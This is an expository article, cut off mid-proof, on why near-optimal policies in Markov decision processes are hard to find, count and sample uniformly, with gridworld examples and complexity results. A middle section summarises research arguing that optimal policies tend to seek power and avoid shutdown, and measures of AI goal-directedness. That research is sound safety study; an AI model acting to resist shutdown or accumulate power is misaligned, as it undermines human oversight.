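# Why near-optimal policies are hard to find and to sample uniformly in large environments

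## Policies, near-optimality and the reasons for wanting a uniform sample

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment and collects rewards. It is the standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation. Most research in the field aims to find a policy that gives the agent as much reward as possible, or close to it.

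A smaller body of work studies near-optimal policies as a group: how many there are, what share of all policies they make up, and what a typical one does. Answering these questions requires counting the near-optimal policies or sampling uniformly from them. Both are generally harder than finding a single near-optimal policy, which can itself be infeasible in large environments.

### A floor with ten cells

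A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward function assigns a number to each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

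As an example, an agent moves around a floor of ten cells, laid out in two rows of five. It starts in the bottom-left cell, and a prize is in the top-right one. The four actions (up, down, left, right) each move the agent one cell, except that a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Entering the prize cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and every other move gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9. This MDP is deterministic. If the floor were slippery, so that the agent sometimes slid sideways, it would still be an MDP but with a different transition function.

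A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action. Probabilities vary continuously, so even a small environment has infinitely many stochastic policies, and people who want to count policies usually consider only deterministic ones. This restriction doesn't lower the best achievable score, because every reward function on a finite MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy, a textbook result that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) note in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

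The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards the agent earns by following it from the start state. The first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by 0.9, the one after by 0.81, and so on. The shortest route to the prize takes five moves, four to the right and one up, so the reward comes on the fifth move and is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.6561. No policy does better, so 0.6561 is the optimal value. Under some policies, the agent zigzags between the rows and arrives late. Most policies never get the agent to the prize, because they send it into a wall or back and forth between two cells forever.

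| What the policy does | Routes | Value | Deterministic policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the prize in 5 moves | 5 | 0.6561 | 5,120 |
| Reaches it in 7 moves | 10 | 0.5314 | 640 |
| Reaches it in 9 moves | 1 | 0.4305 | 4 |
| Never reaches it | none | 0 | 1,042,812 |

The last column can be calculated from the routes. A policy that follows a given five-move route must take a specific action in five cells but can take any of four actions in each of the other five, so 4⁵ = 1,024 policies follow each such route. There are five of these routes, one for each column in which the agent can move up.

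The near-optimal set contains every policy whose value is within a chosen tolerance ε of the optimal value. Its size depends heavily on ε and grows in jumps as ε increases. On this floor, a tolerance of 0.1 includes only the 5,120 optimal policies. A tolerance of 0.15 adds the policies that take seven-move routes, for a total of 5,760. A tolerance of 0.25 adds the four slowest successful policies, and at 0.7 the set contains the entire million, including policies that walk into a wall and stay there.

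*Bad-Policy Density* (Abel, Allen and colleagues, 2021) measures a policy's value from the start state, so what the policy would do in cells the agent never visits doesn't affect its value. Of the 5,120 optimal policies, only 64 would still be optimal wherever the agent began. The rest choose suboptimal actions in some cells off their route.

### How fast the number of policies grows

An environment with S states and A actions has A^S deterministic policies. Four actions and ten states give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, which a laptop can check one by one. Each additional state multiplies the total by four. A ten-by-ten grid has a hundred states, and therefore about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ policies. A computer checking a billion policies per second would need about 5 × 10⁴³ years to check them all.

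A hundred states is very few. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk distinguish two ways of describing a task. An explicit, or "flat", description lists every state. A compact description gives a small set of variables and the rules by which actions change them, and leaves the states implicit. Their toy example is a beach with two yes-or-no variables, whether there is a moat and whether there is a sand castle, which makes four states. A description with twenty such variables would still fit on a page, but the task would have 1,048,576 states. With four actions, the number of deterministic policies would have more than 630,000 digits.

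A problem can be easy to solve even when it has a large number of candidate solutions. A road map contains an enormous number of routes between two cities, but a navigation program finds the shortest one by examining only a tiny fraction of them. Whether the size of the policy space makes a problem hard depends on what one is trying to do with the policies.

### Finding, listing, counting and drawing

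If we lengthen the floor to two rows of fifty cells and keep the prize in the far top corner, the shortest route takes fifty moves. There are fifty such routes. Each fixes the action in fifty cells and leaves it free in the other fifty, so the floor has 50 × 4⁵⁰, or about 6.3 × 10³¹, optimal policies. Only about one policy in 2.5 × 10²⁸ is optimal.

Finding one near-optimal policy is easy here. A search outward from the prize numbers each cell by how many moves away it is, and the agent then always steps to a neighbouring cell with a lower number. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells.

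Listing all the optimal policies is hopeless, and cleverness cannot help, since merely printing the list would take 6.3 × 10³¹ entries.

Counting these policies only requires finding a single 32-digit number, which one line of arithmetic gives on this floor. That arithmetic works because the floor is so regular. It no longer applies when walls and slippery patches are in arbitrary places and the threshold is slightly below the optimum. Abel and colleagues prove that the count is intractable in general.

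Drawing a policy uniformly means giving every member of the set the same chance of being chosen. On the regular floor this is also simple, because one can pick one of the fifty columns at random for the upward move and then fill in the unvisited cells at random. Without such a shortcut, the obvious method is to generate random policies until one belongs to the set, which on this floor would take about 2.5 × 10²⁸ attempts on average.

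A program that finds near-optimal policies can sample them very unevenly, even when every policy it returns is optimal. A planner that always chooses "right" when two moves are equally good will return the same route every time. If it instead tosses a coin between "right" and "up", it moves up in the first column half the time and in the fiftieth column about once in 560 trillion runs. A uniform draw would give all fifty columns the same chance.

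### What the complexity classes mean

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. "Polynomial" growth stays below some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube, and is conventionally considered manageable. "Exponential" growth multiplies the time or memory needed every time the input gets a little longer. A salesman who wants a tour of his cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres can illustrate the standard classes of problems that Littman and colleagues describe.

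P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some program answers in polynomial time. NP is the class in which a "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Whether a short enough tour exists is an NP question because a program can check a proposed tour by adding up its distances, although finding the tour may be hard.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the counting version. It asks for a number, here how many of the possible tours are short enough. A related class, PP, asks only whether more than half of the candidates qualify, and for most purposes the ability to answer that kind of question is as powerful as the ability to count. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since anyone who knows the number also knows whether it is zero.

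PSPACE limits memory but not time. A program that tries every tour in turn can reuse the same memory for each one, so searching for a tour and counting tours both need only polynomial memory, even if the program runs for a very long time. EXP contains the questions that some program can answer in exponential time.

A problem is "hard" for a class if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. A #P-hard problem is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The classes of yes-or-no questions are nested, with P inside NP, NP inside PP, PP inside PSPACE and PSPACE inside EXP. Mathematicians have proved that P is strictly smaller than EXP, so EXP-complete problems are intractable. They have not ruled out that NP, PP and PSPACE all equal P, but almost nobody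 expects this, so hardness for NP, #P or PSPACE is treated as evidence of intractability, though not proof.

Whether a method for finding policies counts as polynomial or exponential can depend on how the task is written down, because running time is measured against the length of the input. A method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of states is polynomial when the description lists every state, but can be exponential when the same task is described compactly.

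The other caution is that hardness results concern the worst case. Given the usual conjectures, they rule out a method that is fast on every instance, but the instances people care about may still be easy. The two-row floor, for example, can be counted by hand, even though it belongs to a class of counting problems that is #P-hard in general. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random instances of problems from PP behaved much like random instances from NP, which suggested to them that practical shortcuts developed for NP problems might carry over. This is only a hint about random instances, but it is a reason not to treat a hardness theorem as a prediction about a particular environment.

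### What the sets are for

One reason to want the near-optimal set is to measure how hard a task is. Abel and colleagues ask why learning is easy in some environments and difficult in others, and find that older measures tend to track one obstacle each. The diameter is the largest number of steps between any two states, which relates to exploration. The environmental norm measures how much value varies among the possible next states. It is zero for every deterministic MDP, so by this measure they are all equally easy. Abel and colleagues propose the bad-policy density, which is the fraction of deterministic policies whose value does not exceed a threshold. The remaining fraction is the good-policy density. On the ten-cell floor with a threshold of 0.5, the good-policy density is 5,760 out of 1,048,576, or 0.55%, and any learner has to rule out the other 99.45%. Random draws from all policies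 will estimate a density of that size well enough. For very small densities, Abel and colleagues propose a scheme that needs uniform draws from sets of good policies.

This use has a weakness. If we add a fifth action to the floor example that does exactly what "right" does, the agent can do nothing new, but the density of good policies rises to about 2.8%, five times what it was, because two actions now produce the useful move. A uniform distribution is always uniform over some way of writing the policies down, so the density depends on any arbitrary choices in how we write them.

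Another reason for wanting a uniform sample is to judge whether an agent's behaviour looks goal-directed. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, are motivated by the worry that AI systems may pursue goals nobody intended, which presupposes that the systems pursue goals at all. They treat a policy as goal-directed to the degree that it is near-optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which give reward in only a few places. Their measure compares two ways of producing a policy. Uniform policy sampling draws every deterministic policy with equal probability. Uniform reward sampling draws a random reward function and then a policy that is optimal or near-optimal for it. A policy's score is its probability under reward sampling divided by its probability under policy sampling. A score of 1 is neutral, and a high score means that reward sampling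 produces the policy much more often than policy sampling does. The sparse variant is the same except that it draws rewards for only some of the transitions.

Exact optimality would be too strict a test because, as Xu and Rivera observe, no real agent is exactly optimal for any reward function of interest. They therefore add a step that draws a tolerance between 0 and 1 and accepts a policy whose expected reward is within that tolerance of the best. Each reward function then has many acceptable policies, and the score depends on how one is chosen. If the random reward is the prize on the ten-cell floor, a uniform pick among the optimal policies gives each of them a chance of 1 in 5,120, about 205 times its chance under policy sampling. A planner with a fixed preference for "right" would always pick the same optimal policy, and the other 5,119 would look less goal-directed only because of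 that preference. Xu and Rivera tested the idea on small MDPs with ten states and then, using looser approximations of the sampling steps, on language models.

Xu and Rivera's definition is one of several similar ones. Orseau and colleagues (2018), whose work they build on, calculate the probability that a system is better described as an agent with a goal than as a device, but they tested this method only in small gridworlds. Vanessa Kosoy's definition of agency weights candidate goals by the length of the shortest program that could specify them, and calculating it requires a search over all utility functions and all universal computers. Sampling is appealing because it looks feasible by comparison, but it works only where someone can obtain near-optimal policies.

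People also want to know whether most good policies pass through a certain state, keep certain options open, or avoid being switched off. For a fixed reward function, a uniform sample from the near-optimal set would answer this directly. Of the 5,120 optimal policies on the ten-cell floor, 1,024 (20%) start with "up". With a tolerance of 0.15, 1,408 of the 5,760 near-optimal policies (24%) do.

The best-known results about what optimal policies tend to do rest on a different average. Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function. For each reward function they ask whether at least one optimal policy takes a given action in a given state, and the probability of a "yes", over a random choice of reward function, is the action's optimality probability. They also define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of the optimal value available from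 it. From that they subtract the reward for being in the state already, which the agent cannot influence, and rescale:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions R, and V* is the optimal value for each. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, a dead end that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, and more options would raise the power further.

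A sufficiently lopsided distribution of rewards can make any action look attractive, so Turner and colleagues do not rest their claims on one distribution. They take a reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, at least as many of the shuffled versions make it optimal to keep options open as to close them off. It follows that when the agent maximises long-run average reward, optimal policies tend to avoid dead ends, and shutdown is often modelled as a dead end. Their example is Pac-Man, where it is better not to be eaten by a ghost at once under most reward functions that could be attached to the game's dynamics, even though most of those functions look nothing like the real score.

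The ten-cell floor shows how much the two averages can differ. In a modified version, the game continues after the agent reaches the prize, and the agent collects 1 for every step it spends in the prize cell, where it can stay by pushing against a wall. If the prize is placed in each of the ten cells in turn, "up" is an optimal first move for the five positions in the top row, so it scores 50% under the averaging of Turner and colleagues. In the original game, only 20% of the optimal policies begin with "up". The 50% describes an agent whose goal is unknown, while the 20% describes the variety of ways to pursue one known goal. Averaging over rewards also requires no sampling within the optimal set, because "up" counts for a reward if even one optimal policy begins with it.

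So these theorems do not show what a typical near-optimal policy does for a reward function that someone has written down. Turner and colleagues restrict them to optimal policies in finite MDPs, and acknowledge that policies learned in complicated environments are rarely optimal, even when they are good. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the argument to a wide range of non-optimal decision procedures, but it also works by varying the agent's goal.

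The choice of average has also been criticized. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models ignorance of an agent's goals by requiring, among other things, that swapping the utilities of two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged. This resembles the vote among shuffled rewards. He objects that the theorems in the reinforcement-learning literature assume a particular kind of goal, a discounted sum of separate rewards, and particular kinds of environment. Using decision trees and arbitrary utilities, he finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but also that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, so predicting its choices requires some knowledge of what it wants. Turner and colleagues also point out that their vote counts every shuffled reward function equally, though designers are more likely to specify some than others.

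## Finding one near-optimal policy as the number of states grows

On the two-row floor, a search outward from the prize finds an optimal policy because each move always has the same result. Value iteration, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, finds an optimal policy in any finite MDP, even when moves have uncertain results, as on a slippery floor. Value iteration is fast when the description lists every state. When the description is compact, its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and for many compact tasks no method can be fast on every instance.

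### Value iteration

Value iteration keeps one number for each state, an estimate of the most an agent can earn from there. The estimates can all start at 0. The method then recalculates every estimate from the old ones, using the Bellman update:

V_{k+1}(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_k(s′) ]

V_k(s) is the estimate for state s after k sweeps, where a sweep updates every state once. R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the agent lands in state s′. For each action, the update averages the old estimates of the possible next states, discounts the average and adds the immediate reward. It then keeps the highest result. If the estimates start at 0, V_k(s) is the most an agent can earn in k steps, so each sweep adds one step. In each state, the resulting policy takes the action that had the highest result in the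 last sweep.

On the ten-cell floor, the first sweep gives a value of 1 to the two cells next to the prize and leaves the others at 0. The second gives 0.9 to the cells two moves away. The fifth gives the start cell 0.6561, and later sweeps change nothing. On a slippery floor, the estimates would usually keep moving towards the true values in smaller and smaller steps.

For each of A actions in each of S states, a sweep sums over S possible next states, so it takes about A × S² operations. With four actions, that is 400 operations for the ten-cell floor and 40,000 for a ten-by-ten grid. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, a sweep takes fewer operations when each action can lead to only a few states. If every move on the grid has a single outcome, a sweep takes only 400.

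The number of sweeps depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every old estimate is within 10 of the truth. Averaging the estimates cannot increase the largest error, and multiplying by γ reduces it, so every new estimate is within 9.9. Each sweep therefore cuts the largest error by at least 1%, and about 687 sweeps cut it a thousandfold. The same reduction takes 66 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and about 6,900 when γ is 0.999. These counts do not depend on the number of states.

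A policy can be less accurate than the estimates it is based on, because a small error can change the action chosen in every state the agent passes through, and the losses add up. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) give a stopping rule that allows for this in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, a survey written in 1995. If no estimate changed by more than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ) in the last sweep, the resulting policy is within ε of optimal from every state. For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the largest change has to fall below about 0.0005, which takes at most 757 sweeps. On the ten-by-ten grid, this requires about 30 million operations and takes well under a second, although the grid has 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies.

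### What polynomial time covers

For a fixed discount factor γ, the time needed is therefore polynomial in the number of states, but value iteration's running time does depend on γ. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling describe an agent that chooses once between a single payment now and a payment of 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.99, the single payment is 98.01 and the small payments have a discounted total of 99. Value iteration starting from zero selects the single payment for the first 458 sweeps, because the estimated total of the small payments takes that long to exceed 98.01. As γ approaches 1, the number of sweeps needed in this example grows faster than 1/(1 − γ), and a discount factor with a few dozen digits can make that number enormous.

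Linear programming avoids the problem by finding the smallest numbers V(s) such that V(s) is never less than R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a. This gives S unknowns and S × A inequalities, which general-purpose methods can solve in time polynomial in the number of states, actions and digits in the input, whatever the discount factor. In 1995, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling reported that the methods with this guarantee ran extremely slowly in practice.

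Other methods can be extremely slow even in small MDPs. Policy iteration repeatedly computes the current policy's value in every state and then switches to better actions. The standard version switches actions in all states at once and takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. A variant that changes one state at a time can pass through 2^(S/2 − 2) policies before reaching the optimum, whatever the discount factor. With 100 states, that is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ policies, in a task that the standard version solves easily.

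Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding an optimal policy is P-complete for tasks with a fixed number of steps, endless tasks with discounting, and endless tasks in which the agent maximises its average reward. A P-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, but if many processors working in parallel could solve it very quickly, they could do the same for every problem in P, which computer scientists consider unlikely. The difficulty comes from random transitions, since parallel computers can solve all three kinds of task very quickly if the transitions are deterministic, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed.

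This result requires the fixed number of steps, or horizon, to be at most polynomial in the size of the MDP. A horizon of a billion takes only ten digits to write down, but value iteration would need a billion sweeps. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can avoid this kind of growth in general. When the horizon is written in binary, deciding whether a given first action is optimal is EXP-complete, even if the description lists every state. This settled a question open since the 1987 paper. Part of the difficulty is that exact values can gain a digit at every step, so storing them can take exponential space.

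### Thirty features and three hundred

Most interesting tasks are described by features rather than by a list of states. A warehouse robot's state might consist of thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether each door is open and whether each shelf is full, which gives 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. If the robot has four actions and each can lead to any state, a single sweep takes 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 146 years at a billion operations per second. If each action has only one possible outcome, a sweep takes about four seconds, and 687 sweeps take 49 minutes.

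Sparse transitions help only while the number of features is small, because each added feature doubles the number of states. Three hundred features give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could store a number for each state. The description of the environment may still be only a few pages long, so an efficient method would have to run in time polynomial in the number of features, which Littman, Dean and Kaelbling call "a considerably more challenging endeavor".

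Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk ask whether any plan for such a task reaches a goal state with a probability above a chosen threshold. Littman had already shown that this question is EXP-complete, and therefore intractable, if the plan can be any policy. The answer would also be of limited use, because in some tasks every good plan is too large to write down. Littman and colleagues therefore consider only plans whose size is polynomial in the length of the task's description.

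### Small plans

A small plan, in this sense, is a flowchart. Each box contains an action, and the choice of the next box can depend on simple conditions about the state. In the beach example from the previous section, digging produces a moat half the time. Building the castle succeeds half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. The fixed sequence "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375. A flowchart that digs up to three times, stops digging once there is a moat and then builds succeeds with probability 0.46875. A flowchart with a loop can repeat actions until the castle is built, which eventually happens with probability 1.

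For flowcharts without loops, including fixed sequences, the plan-existence question is complete for a class called NP^PP. Problems in this class can be solved by guessing an answer and then checking it with a program that can decide questions in PP. Littman and colleagues show that even the checking is hard, using an MDP with a single action. The action sets a list of yes-or-no variables at random and reaches the goal if a given logical formula comes out true. The one-step plan succeeds more than half the time exactly when more than half of the settings make the formula true, and deciding that is PP-complete. If the agent can set some of the variables itself before the rest are drawn at random, it also has to find a good setting, which corresponds to the guessing step.

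Loops raise the complexity of predicting whether a plan succeeds to PSPACE-complete, even when nothing in the task is random. A compact task can contain one variable for each bit of a computer's memory and an action that carries out one step of the computer's program. Repeating that action runs the program, and the agent reaches the goal if the program outputs "yes". A flowchart with a single box in a loop can therefore carry out any computation that uses polynomial memory, however long it runs.

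Both classes lie inside EXP, which suggests that limiting the size of the plan makes compact tasks easier. A program can write down a small plan and check it, whereas an unrestricted policy may need a separate entry for each of 2³⁰⁰ states. However, the best small plan may be worse than the best policy.

In an explicit description, the same restriction makes the problem harder. Finding the best unrestricted policy is P-complete, but finding the best small plan is NP-complete. Littman and colleagues prove this using a puzzle with m conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", where the task is to find one setting of the variables that meets every condition. In the corresponding MDP, the environment first picks a condition at random. The agent then sets the variables one after another and reaches the goal if its setting meets that condition. The state records which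 condition the environment picked, so an unrestricted policy can set the variables to meet that one. A fixed sequence of actions sets the variables the same way every time, so it always reaches the goal only if that setting meets all m conditions.

Value iteration is fast because it can choose the action in each state separately, given the values of the next states. A small plan has to use the same action in many states, so a choice that helps in one may do harm in another. The problem can again be solved in polynomial time if a looping plan is allowed at least as many boxes as there are states, or as there are actions, because it can then reproduce the best policy.

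### Partial observation

So far the agent has known which state it is in. In a partially observed MDP, it gets only clues about its state. For example, a robot in fog can feel a wall but can't see which room it is in. The same clue can call for different actions depending on what happened earlier, so a policy has to respond to the whole history of clues. With two possible clues at each step, there are more than a billion histories of thirty steps.

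Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is then PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon, even with an explicit list of states. They also showed that there is most likely no efficient way to carry out an optimal policy step by step, even if the agent has unlimited time to compute beforehand. If the agent gets no observations, the problem drops to NP-complete, because a policy is then just a fixed sequence of actions, which is short enough to guess and check.

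Littman and colleagues also collect the results for partially observed tasks. In the table below, a class name means that the problem is complete for that class, and a "limited" number of steps is polynomial in the size of the description. EXPSPACE is the class of questions that some program can answer with exponential memory. "Undecidable" means that no program can answer every instance, even with unlimited time.

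| Description and observation | Steps | Any policy | Small plans only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit, full | Limited or unlimited | P | NP |
| Compact, full | Limited | PSPACE | NP^PP |
| Compact, full | Unlimited | EXP | PSPACE |
| Explicit, partial | Limited | PSPACE | NP |
| Compact, partial | Limited | EXPSPACE | NP^PP |
| Explicit, partial | Unlimited | Undecidable | NP |
| Compact, partial | Unlimited | Undecidable | PSPACE |

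Partial observation does not change the last column. Small plans already use little of the information in the state, so hiding some of it does not make them harder to find in this classification.

### What a tolerance changes

Most of these theorems concern exact questions, such as whether an action is optimal or whether a probability is above a threshold. An agent that accepts a near-optimal policy can sometimes avoid the difficulty, mainly because of discounting. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after the first 688 steps total less than 0.1. An agent with a tolerance of 0.1 can therefore plan for those 688 steps and act arbitrarily afterwards.

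This removes several of the obstacles for a fixed discount factor and a fixed tolerance. The task with a billion steps shrinks to one with 688. The P-completeness result no longer applies, because value iteration needs only a fixed number of sweeps and parallel processors can divide the work within each sweep. Even the undecidable problems become solvable in principle, since a program could try every plan for the first 688 steps, although that would take far too long. In the example of the two ways to pay, the totals differ by only 0.99, so an agent with a tolerance of 1 can choose either.

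Without discounting, or with a discount factor extremely close to 1, the long run still matters and much of the difficulty remains. Suppose that an agent in the computer-memory task can either run the program or toss a coin that takes it to the goal half the time. If the program would answer "yes", running it always reaches the goal; otherwise, it never does. Any policy within 0.4 of the best must therefore choose correctly, which requires predicting the outcome of a PSPACE computation. Results for goal probabilities generally carry over to discounted rewards, but Littman and colleagues caution that in compact tasks the two may be equivalent only when the discount factor is exponentially close to 1.

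A tolerance helps more with checking a plan than with finding one. Ten thousand simulated runs will usually estimate a plan's success probability to within 0.01, however many states there are. It is hard to decide whether a probability very close to the threshold is above or below it. Finding a plan is still hard in the worst case. If the agent sets all the variables in the logical formula itself, its plan succeeds either always or never, so it must still solve an NP-complete problem for any tolerance below 1. Littman and colleagues do not analyse approximation, but they mention strong negative results about it by Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk.

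### Continuous states

If the state includes positions or speeds, there are infinitely many states, and a program can usually only approximate the optimal values. The obvious approach is to treat each point on a grid over the space as a state. In *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) proved that when the rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly and the discount factor is fixed, any method needs on the order of (1/ε)^(2n + m) queries about the task in the worst case to compute the optimal values to within ε. Here n is the number of dimensions of the state and m is the number of dimensions of the action. The exponent counts n twice because the transition probabilities depend on both the current state and the next one.

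A robot arm with three joints has three angles and three speeds, so n is 6. It has three motors, so m is 3 and the exponent is 15. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number of queries by 32,768, and dividing it by ten multiplies the number by 10¹⁵. Chow and Tsitsiklis had used an adversary argument for such bounds in an earlier paper, *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control* (1988). Such arguments rely on the fact that a program that examines too few points cannot distinguish between two tasks that differ only in the places it skipped.

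The bound applies to computing the optimal values rather than to finding a good policy. The 1989 paper claimed that similar bounds follow readily for policies. In a 2007 erratum, Chow and Tsitsiklis withdrew their short argument for this, but still considered the claim "most likely to be true".

### Planning one decision at a time

An agent needs only a good action for its current state, not the value of every state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng devised sparse sampling to find such an action. It needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward. *Blazing the trails before beating the path* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2016) describes the method. From the current state, it tries every action and draws a fixed number of next states for each, then repeats this from each of those states down to a fixed depth. It then works backwards through the resulting tree,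 averaging over the sampled next states and taking the best action at each point. This is the same Bellman update, applied only to the states in the tree.

With A actions, C samples per action and a depth of H steps, the tree has about (A × C)^H branches at its lowest level. This number does not depend on the number of states, so the method works even if there are infinitely many. However, it grows exponentially with depth. Cutting off the tree at depth H ignores rewards worth at most γ^H/(1 − γ), if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

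With four actions and ten samples of each, the tree splits into 40 branches at every step, even though ten samples is far fewer than the theoretical guarantee requires. When γ = 0.5, the highest possible value is 2. If the ignored rewards may be worth up to 5% of that, the tree needs a depth of 5 and has 40⁵, or about 100 million, branches at its lowest level, which a computer can handle. When γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10, and keeping the ignored rewards within 5% requires a depth of 29. The lowest level then has about 3 × 10⁴⁶ branches, and a computer that simulated a billion of them per second would need about 10³⁰ years to make a single decision. With γ = 0.99 and a depth of 688, the number of branches would have more than 1,100 digits.

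Sparse sampling lets an agent follow a near-optimal policy in a compact task without anyone writing the policy down, because the agent repeats the procedure at every step to choose its next action. Littman and colleagues note that a program can efficiently simulate a step from a compact description by setting the variables one at a time with the right probabilities. For a fixed discount factor and tolerance, the time needed to choose a near-optimal action therefore grows only polynomially with the number of features. This avoids the hardness results for compact tasks in theory, but the fixed factor is so large that the method is useful in practice only if rewards more than a few steps away hardly matter.

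Greater accuracy also requires many more samples. Grill and colleagues estimate that sparse sampling needs roughly (1/ε)^log(1/ε) samples, which exceeds any fixed power of 1/ε once ε is small enough. If there are K actions, each with at most N possible next states, uniform sampling does better. It needs at most about (1/ε)^(2 + log(KN)/log(1/γ)) samples, which is polynomial in 1/ε. For four actions, two possible next states and γ = 0.9, the exponent is about 21.7.

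Later methods try to reduce computation by concentrating on promising branches. UCT, which became popular in programs for the board game Go, repeatedly follows the actions that look best after an allowance for uncertainty. It performs well in many games, but Grill and colleagues point out that in some MDPs the computation it needs can be worse than doubly exponential. This happens when the best path begins with moves that look bad, because UCT may explore other branches very deeply before it returns to the best path.

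Grill and colleagues propose TrailBlazer, a method in which the number of simulator calls depends on how much of the tree is near-optimal. When the number of possible next states, N, is finite, it needs about (1/ε)^max(2, log(Nκ)/log(1/γ)) calls, where κ lies between 1 and the number of actions and measures how quickly the near-optimal part of the tree branches. In the example with four actions and two next states, the exponent is 19.7 if κ is 4 and 6.6 if κ is 1. Halving the tolerance ε multiplies the number of calls by nearly 900,000 in the first case and by about 100 in the second. When the number of possible next states is infinite, the method can still need only about 1/ε² calls, as ordinary averaging does, provided that the best action is always clearly better than the second best along near-optimal paths.

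Having many near-optimal actions therefore does not reduce the number of samples TrailBlazer needs. It can discard a clearly inferior action after a few samples, but it has to estimate the values of nearly equal actions precisely before it can discard any of them or finish estimating the state's value.

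## Policies that generalise across states, and what they do not guarantee

Sparse sampling and TrailBlazer plan from scratch at every decision and reuse nothing from similar states. Most practical systems instead use function approximation, in which a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, gives a value or an action for any state, including states the agent has never visited. This removes the need to store an entry for each state. Whether the resulting policy is near-optimal depends on how well the formula fits the task, and even when some weights fit perfectly, finding them can be infeasible.

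### Weights instead of a table

The best-understood formulas are linear. Someone chooses d features of each state and action, written φ₁(s, a) to φ_d(s, a), and the program estimates the value of taking action a in state s as a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

The policy then takes the action with the highest estimate. The warehouse robot with 300 yes-or-no variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, but a linear formula with one weight per variable for each of four actions has only 1,200 weights. A neural network does the same with more weights and a more flexible formula.

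A parametrised policy computes the action directly, without first estimating values. In *Policy Search via Density Estimation*, Ng, Parr and Koller give the example of an agent on a line that chooses between two actions. At position x it takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ₁ − θ₂x)), so the two parameters θ₁ and θ₂ determine its behaviour at infinitely many positions. They point out that a simple policy can perform very well even where the values are complicated and hard to approximate.

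Whether a weighted sum of features can match the optimal values depends on the features. On the ten-cell floor, the optimal value of a cell m moves from the prize is 0.9^(m − 1). No weighted sum of row and column numbers equals this in every cell. The single feature 0.9^m does, with a weight of 1/0.9, but computing it requires knowing each cell's distance from the prize, which is already enough to solve the task.

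Small errors also add up. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) shows that the policy's loss is at most twice the sum of the largest estimation error at each step. If every estimate is within 0.01 of the optimal action value, the policy loses at most 1 over 50 steps. This guarantee requires accurate estimates in every state, which a program can't check when there are 2³⁰⁰ states.

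### When the optimal values are exactly linear

Suppose the features fit perfectly, so that some vector of d unknown weights, θ*, gives the optimal value of every action in every state. Weisz and colleagues prove that, even then, no polynomial in d bounds the number of measurements a planner may need.

The planner knows the features and can query a simulator for any state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts H steps. As in sparse sampling, the planner only has to return an action for the current state, and the resulting policy must be within 9/128, or about 0.07, of optimal. In the worst case, the number of queries any such planner needs is exponential in d or in H, whichever is smaller. With discounting and no fixed horizon, it is exponential in d.

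The proof uses a branching tree in which one action, hidden among a huge number of others, is the best choice at every point. Taking it gives a reward and ends the game. Any other action gives no reward and leads one level down, unless it repeats an earlier action, which ends the game. On the last level, the other actions instead give a reward of 1 with a tiny probability.

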